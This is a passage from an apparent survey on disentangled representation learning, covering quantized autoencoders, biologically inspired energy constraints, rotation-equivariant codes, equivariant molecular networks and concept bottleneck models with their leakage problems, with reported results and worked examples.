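The experiments used 3D-Shapes, photographs of the MPI3D robot arm, and two harder sets of rendered scenes, Falcor3D and Isaac3D. Every model had twice as many latent units as factors, and each quantized unit had ten values. The main score, modularity, divides each unit's information about its best-matched factor by its information about all factors, then rescales the result so that an even spread gives 0 and a single factor gives 1. With two factors, a 90-to-10 split scores 0.8 on modularity and 0.53 on DCI disentanglement. A second score, explicitness, measures how well a linear model can predict the factors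 from the units.

| Model | Modularity: 3D-Shapes | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Average modularity | Average explicitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| β-VAE | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Quantized autoencoder | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Quantized, no weight decay | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
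| Vector quantization with weight decay | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.22 |

Quantization and weight decay both contribute. The last row shows an older method that learns whole vectors as codes instead of a list of values for each unit. Its modularity is fairly good, but a linear model can hardly predict the factors from its codes. The two VAEs did better than the quantized autoencoder at keeping each factor in a single unit. Quantization also helped an InfoGAN, whose generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The InfoGAN's average modularity rose from 0.52 to 0.71.

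These data sets suit the method because their factors take a limited number of values, the images have almost no noise, and every combination of values occurs. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fitted their method to such benchmarks. They find it encouraging that some factors take four times as many values as a unit can. But a ten-value unit can't distinguish forty levels, so reproducing such a factor accurately requires information from a second unit. Noise would cause a similar problem, because reproducing it would use up codes needed to represent the factors.

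### Fixed values and two more penalties

*Tripod* (Hsu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) replaces the learned codebooks with twelve evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, so it doesn't need the two codebook losses. It adds a penalty on statistical dependence among the units and another on the decoder's mixed second derivatives, which are zero for units in different blocks of an additive decoder.

An autoencoder can reduce the usual derivative penalty without separating the factors. If a pixel equals z₁z₂, its mixed derivative is 1. If the encoder doubles both units, the decoder can produce the same pixel by computing z₁z₂/4, and the mixed derivative falls to ¼. Tripod prevents this by multiplying each derivative by the spread of the units involved and dividing the penalty by the total for all second derivatives.

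Tripod's average modularity was 0.78, compared with 0.68 for the 2023 method in the same network. Removing the derivative penalty reduced Tripod's score to 0.70, and removing the dependence penalty reduced it to 0.73. Allowing each unit 144 values instead of 12 reduced it most, to 0.56, so coarse rounding is the most important of the three ingredients. However, the 2023 method had scored 0.77 in its original network, so Tripod's advantage may depend on the network.

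The number of values is also hard to choose without labels. Hsu and colleagues suggest starting with too few and adding more until reconstruction stops improving, which assumes that the true factors are close to the most compact description of the data. In their experiments, they used labels to pick the saved version of each model with the highest modularity.

### Finding a grid in the data

A codebook imposes a grid on the latent values whether or not the factors have one. In 2024, Vitória Barin-Pacela and co-workers proved that a grid in the data can help recover the factors. Suppose squares of every colour are common in the left half of the picture and rare in the right half. The joint density of position and colour then has a sharp edge at the middle position, parallel to the colour axis. A smooth invertible generating process can bend this edge but can't remove it.

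If every factor has such edges, and their locations don't depend on the other factors, a model can recover the grid by learning a smooth map that lines the edges up with its units. The units then indicate which half of the picture the square is in, but not necessarily its position within that half. The factors can be correlated, and some combinations can be missing. The theorem does not apply to smooth densities such as a Gaussian, which have no edges.

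Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, turn this theorem into a training penalty called Cliff, which doesn't use a codebook. They estimate the density of the latent values in each mini-batch by placing a small Gaussian at every data point. The penalty has three parts:

1. The first rewards units whose density changes steeply in a few places and little elsewhere. After a 45-degree rotation, an edge runs diagonally, so the density of each single unit changes more gradually.
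2. The second compares where one unit's density is steep at different values of another unit, and penalises any differences.
3. The third keeps the values spread out, because the first could otherwise be satisfied by collapsing them all to a point.

On images of two balls whose positions had such edges, Cliff's mean correlation coefficient was 0.71. A method that encourages the latent values to fill a rectangle scored 0.61, and additive decoders scored 0.38, which the paper attributes to overlapping balls. On 3D-Shapes, DCI disentanglement was 0.80 with Cliff and 0.70 for a β-VAE alone. The group chose the training settings using this score, which requires labels, so the result doesn't show how well Cliff works without them.

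### Why separate neurons use less energy

Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, show that these two facts can favour neurons that each encode one factor. They measure energy use by the average squared activity. They also penalise large weights, because a network could otherwise shrink its activity almost to zero and amplify it again when reading it out.

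Suppose that two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, have mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. A linear neuron has activity z = m₁e₁ + m₂e₂ + b. Because the factors are independent, they can both take their least favourable values at once. The constant b, called the bias, must therefore be at least a(|m₁| + |m₂|) to prevent negative activity. With the smallest possible bias, the average energy is

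E[z²] = σ²(m₁² + m₂²) + a²(|m₁| + |m₂|)² = (σ² + a²)(m₁² + m₂²) + 2a²|m₁||m₂|.

The final term is an extra cost for mixing, and it disappears if either weight is zero.

For example, if the square's position and colour are uniform between −1 and 1, then σ² = ⅓. A neuron that carries one factor needs a bias of 1, so two of them use 2 × (⅓ + 1) = 2.67 units of energy. The two neurons in the rotated code have the same variance, but each needs a bias of 1.41, so they use 2 × (⅓ + 2) = 4.67 units, or 75% more.

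Whittington and colleagues prove a similar result for a network that receives only linear mixtures of the factors, provided that the factors affect the data in perpendicular directions and by equal amounts. They later corrected this theorem, which holds only if the neurons' activity is a linear function of the factors. Otherwise, a pair of neurons can represent a quantity without biases, with one active when it is positive and the other when it is negative. The correction includes a rotated code of this kind that uses half the energy of the best linear code and has the same penalty on its read-out weights. Pairs that each carry one factor would use the same energy as the rotated pairs, so minimizing energy would not favor them.

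This matters because many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for any negative input and can easily form such pairs. The evidence for nonlinear networks therefore comes from experiments. Whittington and colleagues first trained linear networks on mixtures of six independent factors. The hidden neurons separated the factors only when the network had all the constraints, and a penalty favouring sparse activity did not have the same effect. In ReLU networks with five hidden layers, every layer separated the factors, but when the researchers cubed each input, only the later layers did. Nonlinear autoencoders also needed all the constraints to separate the factors.

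The image models were VAEs with non-negative latent means and a penalty on some of the decoder's weights. The divergence term in the VAE loss already discourages high activity. On 3D-Shapes and dSprites, these models generally had a higher mutual information gap than β-VAEs and still reconstructed images well. In 2023, however, Hsu and colleagues tested an autoencoder with the same biological constraints on their four data sets, and its average modularity was 0.56, slightly below the β-VAE's 0.58. The two comparisons used different scores and networks.

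### Missing combinations matter more than correlation

The energy argument uses independence mainly to ensure that both factors can take their least favourable values together. Correlated factors can do this too. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, find the exact condition for linear autoencoders. Measure the factors s₁ and s₂ from their averages, and reverse any factor that extends further below its average than above it. Separate neurons are then optimal if and only if every possible mixture, with nonzero weights w₁ and w₂, satisfies

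(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂E[s₁s₂] > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)².

The first term is the squared bias of a mixed neuron, and the right-hand side is the sum of the squared biases of two separate neurons. The remaining term accounts for correlation.

Suppose that position and colour are each either −1 or 1 and match in 90% of images, so their correlation is 0.8. A neuron that encodes position minus colour needs a bias of 2 to keep its activity non-negative in the rare images with position −1 and colour 1. The left-hand side is 4 − 1.6 = 2.4, and the right-hand side is 2. Separate neurons are therefore more efficient than this mixture, and the same is true for every other mixture.

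Suppose that position and colour vary between −1 and 1 and are uncorrelated, but are never both extreme, so their sum never falls below −1.2. A neuron that holds the sum needs a bias of only 1.2. The square of that bias is 1.44, which is less than 2, so mixing saves energy. In general, separate neurons are optimal if the data include every combination of the factors' extreme values.

Dorrell and colleagues constructed a data set in which removing a single point changed the best code from one with a separate neuron for each factor to one with neurons that mix factors. This sensitivity comes from requiring perfect reconstruction, which makes a rare point count as much as a common one. If the network can make small errors, very rare points don't affect the best code.

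In tests of nonlinear networks, including the quantized autoencoder on part of Isaac3D, removing corners reduced modularity much more than adding a similar amount of dependence while keeping every extreme combination. Removing data from the middle also reduced modularity less than removing corners did. Quantized units therefore have the same weakness as non-negative ones, although the energy proof does not cover them.

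The range condition also helps explain two experiments on grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. In one experiment, rewards stayed in the same places all day, and the cells' firing locations shifted towards them. In the other, periods with rewards in particular places alternated with periods of random rewards, and the cells continued to represent location alone. Location and reward were dependent in both experiments, but only the second allowed every combination of the two. Dorrell and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simulated network, in which separate neurons represented location and reward unless every room had fixed rewards.

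When factors are dependent, a neuron that encodes only one of them can also seem to mix several. In another simulation, each neuron tracked one of three objects whose positions were correlated. To someone who knew about only two of the objects, the neurons tracking the third would seem to mix those two.

### Comparing β-VAE units with neurons in macaques

The same question about single units and factors arises in real brains. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested whether single latent units in β-VAEs matched single neurons in a face-processing area of the macaque brain. They used existing recordings of 159 neurons, made while the animals looked at 2,100 photographs of faces, and trained the β-VAEs on the same photographs.

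To do this, they predicted each neuron's firing rate from the latent units with a regression that favours few nonzero weights. Their alignment score is high if one unit has most of the weight and low if many units share it. The score resembles DCI completeness, with neurons in place of factors.

For comparison, the researchers selected small groups of neurons and scored them the same way against the whole population. Even these groups fell short of a perfect score, because several neurons responded similarly. The β-VAEs scored about as high as these groups (p = 0.43 for the difference) and higher than every other model tested, including ordinary VAEs, a deep face-recognition network and a handcrafted model of faces (p < 0.01 in each case).

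Higgins and colleagues also replaced the real neurons with linear combinations of them, and the scores fell sharply. The match therefore depends on the individual neurons, not just on the information in the whole population. Across 400 β-VAEs, alignment correlated (r = 0.96) with a measure of disentanglement that requires no labels.

The meaning of the matched units is less clear. When 300 people chose labels for 11 units from 17 options, an average of 32% agreed on the most popular label, compared with 12% expected by chance. Agreement on individual units ranged from 11% to 71%. Since nobody knows the true factors behind the photographs, the experiment can't establish that the neurons or the units recovered them. A high alignment score also doesn't mean that the model predicts a neuron's activity accurately, because the score depends on how the regression weights are distributed.

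The paper concludes that disentangling is a plausible learning objective for the visual brain. The match supports this, but different learning rules could produce similar codes. The match also doesn't test the energy explanation, because the units of a standard β-VAE can take negative values.

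## Rotations, which do not fit on a single unit

The angle of an object that can turn all the way round has one degree of freedom, but it doesn't fit on a single unit. A full turn brings the object back to where it started, whereas a unit's values lie along a line, and no training loss can change that. Rotation therefore violates an assumption behind the constraints described so far, that a factor with one degree of freedom can fit on one unit.

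### Why a full turn needs more than one number

Suppose an encoder has one unit for the direction in which a chair faces, and let h(θ) be that unit's value for a picture of the chair at angle θ. The pictures at 0° and 360° are identical, so h(0°) = h(360°). Suppose also that the encoder is continuous, so that a tiny change in the picture causes only a tiny change in the value. Two opposite views of the chair must then have the same value:

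1. Let d(θ) = h(θ + 180°) − h(θ), the difference between the values for the opposite view and for the view itself.
2. Half a turn later, d(θ + 180°) = h(θ + 360°) − h(θ + 180°) = h(θ) − h(θ + 180°) = −d(θ).
3. So d(0°) and d(180°) are either both zero or of opposite sign. Since d is continuous, it must be zero at some angle from 0° to 180°.
4. At that angle, the chair and the same chair turned by 180° have the same value.

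For example, the value might rise steadily from 0 to 1 as the chair turns from 0° to 350°, then fall back to 0 over the last 10°. It is 0.5 at 175°, where the chair shows its back, and again at 355°, where it shows its front. A decoder that receives only 0.5 can't determine which view to draw. Training can narrow the fall to a single degree, which makes the ambiguity rarer but doesn't remove it. To distinguish all the angles, the value would have to jump from 1 to 0, so two almost identical pictures would have values at opposite ends of the scale. The azimuth unit of the inverse graphics network also had a jump, though this argument would require one only if the faces turned through a full circle.

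Hue has the same problem, because the colour scale runs from red through green and blue back to red. Models can still score well on 3D-Shapes, where three of the factors are hues. Each hue takes only ten values, so a unit's value can jump between two neighbouring hues, where the dataset has no images.

### Two units on a circle

The simplest repair uses two units, u₁ = cos θ and u₂ = sin θ. The views at 175° and 355° now have the codes (−0.996, 0.087) and (0.996, −0.087), and the code returns smoothly to its start after a full turn. Turning the chair by an angle α changes the code to

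u₁′ = u₁ cos α − u₂ sin α and u₂′ = u₁ sin α + u₂ cos α.

The angle thus has its own block, but neither unit holds it alone.

The two units can also take values that match no angle, such as (0, 0), where the Gaussian distribution of an ordinary VAE is densest. A model can avoid this by dividing each pair by its length, so that every latent value lies on a circle. Using a circle assumes that the factor is cyclic. Size, for example, is not, and on a full circle the smallest and largest objects would be neighbours. In a later thesis, Tonnaer handles such factors by spreading their values over only nine tenths of the circle, which leaves a gap between the two extremes.

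### Latent values that are rotations

A chair that can also tip over has three degrees of freedom, and three ordinary units can't represent all its orientations without a jump either. Falorsi, de Haan and colleagues (2018), in *Explorations in Homeomorphic Variational Auto-Encoding*, built a VAE whose latent value is itself a three-dimensional rotation. The encoder outputs an average rotation and a spread. To draw a sample, the model picks a random vector of three numbers, converts it into a rotation whose axis is the vector's direction and whose angle is the vector's length, and combines that rotation with the average.

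The encoder still computes ordinary numbers, which a fixed formula must convert into the average rotation, and some formulas reintroduce the jump. Quaternions, a common choice in computer graphics, describe a turn by θ about the vertical axis as (cos θ/2, 0, 0, sin θ/2). A full turn changes this from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (−1, 0, 0, 0), although the chair looks the same. A safer formula starts from two vectors of three numbers. It scales the first to length 1, removes from the second any part that points along the first, scales the result to length 1, and takes a third vector perpendicular to both. The three vectors are the rows of the rotation matrix, which changes continuously as the chair turns.

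Falorsi and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial data made by applying random rotations to one fixed vector in 64 dimensions. They followed 1,000 continuous paths through the data and looked for steps where the autoencoder's code changed unusually fast.

| How the code represents the rotation | Reconstruction error | Paths with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Two vectors | 0.01 | 0% |
| Quaternion | 0.29 | 99.2% |
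| Axis and angle, encoded separately | 0.29 | 100% |
| One vector, its length giving the angle | 4.02 | 100% |
| Three ordinary units, read as angles | 14.7 | 100% |

The group then used a million pictures of a cube with coloured faces and corners. The best model's decoder applied the latent rotation to a learned description of the cube before drawing it. Its negative log-likelihood was 46.9 (lower is better), compared with 140.7 for a VAE with three ordinary units and 55.7 for one with thirty.

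Much of this success came from other parts of the design. With an ordinary decoder, the two-vector model scored 123.6, worse than the quaternion model's 111.8. The best model also needed two penalties; without them, its score worsened from about 45 to 235. One penalty used the fact that turning the cube about the camera's line of sight only rotates the picture. The other used pairs of pictures known to show similar orientations. The ordinary VAEs did not use these penalties. A latent space of the right shape makes a continuous code possible, but training may not find one.

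### Defining disentanglement by transformations

"One unit per factor" is a poor definition of success if some factors need two or more units. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) replace factors with transformations, such as moving an object or changing its colour. They assume that the transformations form a group, meaning that any two can be combined, each can be undone, and one of them changes nothing.

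The definition relies on equivariance. An encoder h is equivariant if transforming the picture and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it first and then applying a matching transformation to the code:

h(g·x) = ρ(g)·h(x),

where g is the transformation of the picture x and ρ(g) is its counterpart on the code. The cosine and sine pair is equivariant, because turning the chair by 30° turns the pair by 30°.

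Suppose the group splits into subgroups, G = G₁ × … × Gₙ, whose transformations don't affect one another. A representation is disentangled with respect to this split if it is equivariant and each subgroup has its own block, which no other subgroup can change. It is linearly disentangled if each transformation also acts on its block as a matrix. The definition allows blocks of any size.

Higgins and colleagues use the example of an object on a grid that reappears on the opposite side when it leaves an edge, and whose colour also cycles. A VAE variant learned roughly one unit each for horizontal position, vertical position and colour, but these units did not preserve the cycles. Three cosine and sine pairs, one for each factor, do preserve them. On a grid with eight columns, each step to the right, including the step from the last column to the first, rotates the pair for horizontal position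 by 45° and leaves the other two unchanged.

One weakness is that the definition doesn't determine which split of the transformations to use. On the same grid with eight colours, one transformation could move the object a step and also advance its colour, while another advances only the colour. Together they produce every combination of column and colour, and their order doesn't matter, so they give an equally valid split. The matching code holds the column in one block and the colour number minus the column number, modulo eight, in the other. Higgins and colleagues consider such splits unnatural and suggest that an agent could find the natural one by acting in the world, but they leave the method for later work.

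The definition also rules out some blocks that a user might want. Tipping a chair forward by 90° and then turning it by 90° about the vertical axis gives a different result from doing the two in the opposite order. Rotations about three fixed axes therefore don't form independent subgroups, and all three must share a block. Within any block, the definition accepts every choice of coordinate axes. *A Metric for Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) checks a score based on the linear version of the definition. Two angles encoded as cosine and sine pairs had almost zero error, and the error stayed there after a random linear transformation mixed the four numbers. A code can therefore score perfectly even if every unit depends on both angles.

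Many changes in pictures don't form a group. No series of reversible steps changes a chair into a table the way rotations change one view of an object into another. Rotating a solid object also hides parts that can't be recovered from the picture alone.

### Learning from known turns

Hugo Caselles-Dupré and co-workers proved in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) that, even with the right split, a model needs information about the transformations between still images as well as the images themselves.

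The LSBD-VAE, introduced in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues, 2020), places each cyclic factor on its own circle and trains partly on pairs of pictures with a known transformation between them. Suppose the encoder places one view of a chair at 20° and a second view, known to be rotated 90° further, at 116°. Undoing the known rotation brings the second code back to 26°. Training penalises the gap between 20° and 26°, and the decoder receives their average, 23°, for the first view and 113° for the second. The spread that remains after undoing known transformations, measured over a whole data set, also serves as a score, with zero for a perfect code.

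The experiments used pictures of a square, an arrow and an aeroplane, each with two cyclic factors of 64 values. None of the usual VAE methods scored well. LSBD-VAE scored close to zero, where lower is better, on the square and the arrow, and also did well on the aeroplane. A few labelled pairs were enough to train it, as were 50 random walks of 100 steps, which a robot could record while moving. The competing method in *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020), which also learns how transformations act on the code, did fairly well on the aeroplane but not on the square or arrow.

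Tonnaer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully fair, since most of the other methods used no information about the group, while their method, LSBD-VAE, needs the number and type of cyclic factors in advance. LSBD-VAE also had a low mutual information gap, which is expected when two units share a factor.

### A square and an arrow

The circle works for a chair that looks different from every side, but it fails when one encoder must handle objects with different symmetries. For example, an arrow looks the same only after a full turn, while a square looks the same after every quarter turn.

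No encoder, continuous or not, can store rotation alone in a block of units if one of the objects is a square. Such a block must take the same four values for every object, because any difference between objects would be leakage, and each quarter turn must move it to the next value. But a quarter turn doesn't change the picture of a square, so it can't change the code.

Leaving out perfect squares doesn't solve the problem. A square with a tiny dent in one corner looks nearly the same in all four orientations, but the block must still give them four values a fixed distance apart. The encoder's output therefore has to change more abruptly as the dent shrinks.

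*Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny, 2021) makes this argument with a black image and an equilateral triangle, and also proves a general theorem. If a finite group of transformations acts on the space of all images, no continuous encoder can confine the group's action to its own block while keeping all other information elsewhere. For example, a picture of an arrow can gradually fade into a copy turned by 90°. Every stage of the fade is an image, so the block must always have one of its four values. Because it starts with one value and ends with another, it must jump between them, which a continuous encoder does not allow.

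The theorem covers all possible images, including such blends, and allows no leakage. For a collection containing only arrows, a circle is enough. If some leakage is acceptable, a pair of units can also handle the dented square by shrinking towards (0, 0) as the dent disappears, though the pair's length then carries information about the shape. Half a turn leaves a plain bar unchanged but reverses the pair, so the pair must be (0, 0) whether the bar is upright or lying down. Another unit that changes sign with every quarter turn could distinguish these two positions. Representing rotation therefore takes more units as the objects become more varied.

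Bouchacourt and colleagues saw a similar spread in experiments. When they trained VAEs on handwritten 4s in ten orientations, changing one unit mostly rotated the digit. When they used all ten digits, the effect of a rotation was spread over many units and not confined to any small subspace. They also trained an autoencoder that was given the angle between two pictures and could represent it only by rotating the first two units. It worked for some digits, but on 2,000 random shapes it often produced a different, stereotyped shape. They can't rule out that a larger network with more data would do better, since the theorem excludes a perfect encoder but doesn't limit how close one can come.

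### Operators that act on the whole code

Their alternative gives each transformation its own operator, a rule for changing the code that can affect every unit. They call a representation disentangled if it is equivariant and each operator corresponds to a single transformation.

For quarter turns, their shift operator divides the code into lists of four numbers and moves every number one place along its list, with the last going to the front. The following lists are invented:

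| Object | Code | After a quarter turn |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 5, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 5, 1, 0 |
| Bar | 3, 0, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 0, 3 |
| Square | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Dented square | 1.9, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1.9, 2, 2 |

The square's code stays the same, and the dented square's four codes are as close together as its pictures. The operator handles all the objects without a jump. It needs only a linear encoder if the transformation moves every pixel through a cycle of the same length, as a quarter turn does on a grid with no central pixel.

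The table gives mean squared errors on test images, with ten steps for each transformation. For the last column, the model estimated the size of the rotation or shift by comparing the codes of the two images.

| Data | Rotation block of two units | Shift operator | Shift operator, size unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shapes, turned | 0.0208 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |
| Random shapes, moved sideways | 0.0352 | 0.0052 | 0.0097 |
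| Digits, turned | 0.0660 | 0.0004 | 0.0035 |
| Digits, moved sideways | 0.0838 | 0.0079 | not tested |

The group also combined four rotations with five horizontal and five vertical shifts by stacking one operator for each transformation, with a linear layer between operators. The error was 0.0049 on shapes and 0.0040 on digits.

These tests are small, with a finite number of steps, and training requires pairs of transformed images. Bouchacourt and colleagues say it is unclear how to extend the approach to local deformations, several objects that move separately, or objects that turn out of the picture plane. The new definition is also much weaker. An image's raw pixels already satisfy it for quarter turns, because turning the image moves the pixels around in cycles of four. The operator lets a user turn an object without changing its shape, which was much of the purpose of a dedicated unit,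 but the user cannot read the angle from any one unit.

### Equivariant networks for molecules

Some architectures guarantee equivariance before any training. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, except near the edges. Networks that predict the properties of molecules can be built to be equivariant to rotations. Besides ordinary channels, called scalars, they have channels that hold vectors in space. The network can add vectors, rescale them and measure their lengths, but it cannot treat their x, y and z coordinates differently. When the molecule turns, the vectors turn with it and the scalars stay the same, so the scalars contain no information about the molecule's orientation.

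This doesn't separate a molecule's composition (which atoms it contains) from its geometry (how they are arranged). The distances between atoms don't change when the molecule turns, so scalars can hold both composition and geometry. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) compared ten such models. Six were equivariant models trained on energies or on an electronic property called the HOMO–LUMO gap. The other four were models or variants chosen to vary design and data.

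All six models were trained on QM9, a dataset of small organic molecules. Of the other four, one was an equivariant model trained on millions of other structures, and three were models without vector channels.

Steier passed 2,000 molecules through each model and recorded the activations of its final layer. Steier then used linear regression to remove everything in the activations that could be predicted from the proportions of the elements and the number of atoms. A second linear model used what was left to predict the HOMO–LUMO gap, the energy difference between a molecule's highest occupied and lowest empty electron levels. It explained between 8.1% and 53.3% of the variation in the gap.

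The training task mattered more than the architecture. Models trained to predict the gap scored between 0.44 and 0.53. When Steier trained the same architectures to predict energy instead, PaiNN fell from 0.53 to 0.31 and MACE from 0.44 to 0.08, although both are equivariant. ANI-2x, which is not equivariant and had been trained on energies from more varied data, scored 0.33. More varied data also helped MACE, which reached 0.36 after training on energies and forces from the millions of other structures.

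Equivariance did affect where information was stored in MACE. The dipole moment measures how unevenly charge is spread and has a direction, and MACE's vector channels predicted it better than its scalar channels did (0.59 against 0.38). The gap has no direction, and the scalar channels predicted it better (0.76 against 0.34). ViSNet also has scalar and vector channels but did not show this pattern, so having both kinds is not enough to produce it.

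The main score favours models trained on the gap, since they learned to make that quantity easy to read out. The score is therefore weak evidence about geometry in general. A separate test compared pairs of molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements, so composition could not distinguish them. A linear classifier on the remaining activations judged up to 94.6% of the pairs correctly.

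The separation is also only linear. After the regression removed composition, decision trees could still recover the average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone, with scores between 0.68 and 0.95. Steier treats these scores as misleading and recommends linear models for such tests. The scores also mean that the part meant to hold only geometry still contained information about composition, in a form that a later nonlinear layer could use.

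## Units trained on named concepts, from image classifiers to language models

The most direct way to decide what a unit represents is to train it on labels. A concept bottleneck model has one hidden unit for each property on a human-written list, such as "black wings" or "bone spur". Training pushes each unit to match the labels for its property, and the network computes its final answer from these units alone. The labels determine which unit represents which property, so a code that mixes the coloured square's position and colour evenly would not fit them. However, a unit can still carry information about things other than its property.

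Researchers call such properties concepts. A concept can be a generative factor, such as the colour of a bird's wing, or a consequence of one, such as the swelling around an arthritic knee. In concept training, the label is the value that the unit should take, whereas gradient routing uses labels only to choose which units learn from an example. Networks built from known gene pathways also have named units, but the names come from how the units are connected.

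### Birds and knees

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave a simple recipe for turning an ordinary classifier into one of these models. One resizes a layer so that it has as many units as there are concepts, and adds a loss that compares each unit with its label. This splits the network into a concept predictor g, which maps an image x to the concept units, and a label predictor f, which maps those units to the answer:

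answer = f(g(x)).

Systems of this kind for faces and animals date back to at least 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent: g learns to predict the concept labels from images, while f learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only at test time.
- Sequential: g learns in the same way, and f then learns from g's outputs.
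- Joint: both parts learn at once, with a loss that adds the error in the answer to λ times the error in the concepts.

One task was to grade arthritis severity from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had also graded. The other was to sort 11,788 bird photographs into 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no attributes. The attribute labels were noisy, so the group replaced each one with the majority label for that species. The X-ray column shows the root mean square error.

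| Training | X-ray severity error | Birds, wrong species | Birds, wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the X-rays, where the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by between two and seven percentage points. An ordinary network has no concept units, so Koh and colleagues measured its attribute errors by training linear models to predict the attributes from its hidden layers.

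They also tested what happens when a misleading pattern in the training data disappears, by pasting each species onto its own type of background and then shuffling the backgrounds at test time. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the joint bottleneck in 48.2%. Several species share each attribute, so an attribute occurs on many backgrounds during training and a unit is less likely to depend on any one of them.

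### Correcting a single concept

Suppose a label predictor computes the severity of arthritis from two concepts, each graded from 0 to 3:

severity = 0.2 + 0.5 × (narrowing of the joint) + 0.4 × (bone spurs).

In this example with invented weights, the concept units for one X-ray output 1 for narrowing and 2 for bone spurs, so the predicted severity is 0.2 + (0.5 × 1) + (0.4 × 2) = 1.5. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets that unit to 0, which lowers the prediction to 0.7 without retraining the network.

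Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying in the true labels. Correcting just two concepts reduced the X-ray error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird task, accuracy rose little until several corrections had been made, even though each one covered a whole group of attributes, such as all the wing colours. The simulation assumes that the expert never makes a mistake, and no radiologist or birdwatcher took part.

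The training scheme affected how well corrections worked. The independent model had the lowest X-ray error once all ten concepts were correct, because its label predictor had learned from true concept labels. In a joint model with a very small λ, corrections slightly increased the error because the units no longer matched their concepts closely. Koh and colleagues also found that corrections helped less with a linear label predictor than with a small nonlinear network, but could not explain why.

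A correction changes a value inside the model, not the patient. If swelling is a symptom of arthritis, correcting the swelling unit can improve the diagnosis, but reducing the patient's swelling would not cure the disease.

### Correct units that carry something else

A unit that should be 1 if the coloured square is red and 0 otherwise could output 0.80 for a red square at the left edge of the image and 0.99 for one at the right edge. Later layers can then read the square's position from the decimals, so a user who sets the unit to exactly 1 would also change the position those layers receive. Concept accuracy does not reveal this leakage, because the unit is always correct when its output is rounded to the nearest whole number.

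Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by training models with only one concept unit on the knee X-rays. A predictor given the true grade of a single concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint models with one unit for the same concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten units. The single unit must therefore have carried information about severity that its concept does not contain. The ten true grades together gave an error of 0.16, so an inadequate list of concepts was not the cause.

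The sequential models, which train their concept units without reference to the final task, came much closer to the predictor with the true grade. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that training the units this way is not enough to prevent leakage. They trained two units to detect the handwritten digits 4 and 5, using only images of other digits. The correct label was always "no", so the true labels could not help a second network tell odd digits from even ones. But when given the two units' outputs, that network was right 69% of the time. A unit's output depends on how close an image lies to a boundary, such as the one between "4" and "not 4", and this distance differs from digit to digit.

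In their next experiment, the task was to predict whether at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true. Given only the first two concepts, the answer is certain when they agree and has even odds when they differ. This gives an AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, of 0.875. A joint model with units for just those two concepts scored 0.999, so its units must have carried the third concept as well. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the new unit did not represent that concept reliably across runs and sometimes carried information about the other two.

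Rounding every unit to 0 or 1 removes the decimals, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a good deal about simple images such as digits.

### A limit on what each unit may carry

The usual concept loss rewards a unit for encoding its concept but does not penalise it for encoding other information. In the extreme case, a unit could encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) therefore argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that these models lack a bottleneck, despite their name.

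Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds the missing penalty. Besides predicting the concept from the unit, it must be possible to predict the unit from the concept. Formally, the penalty reduces

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ),

the information that unit Zⱼ gives about the image X once one knows the concept Cⱼ. This quantity is zero if the unit's distribution is the same for every image with the same label.

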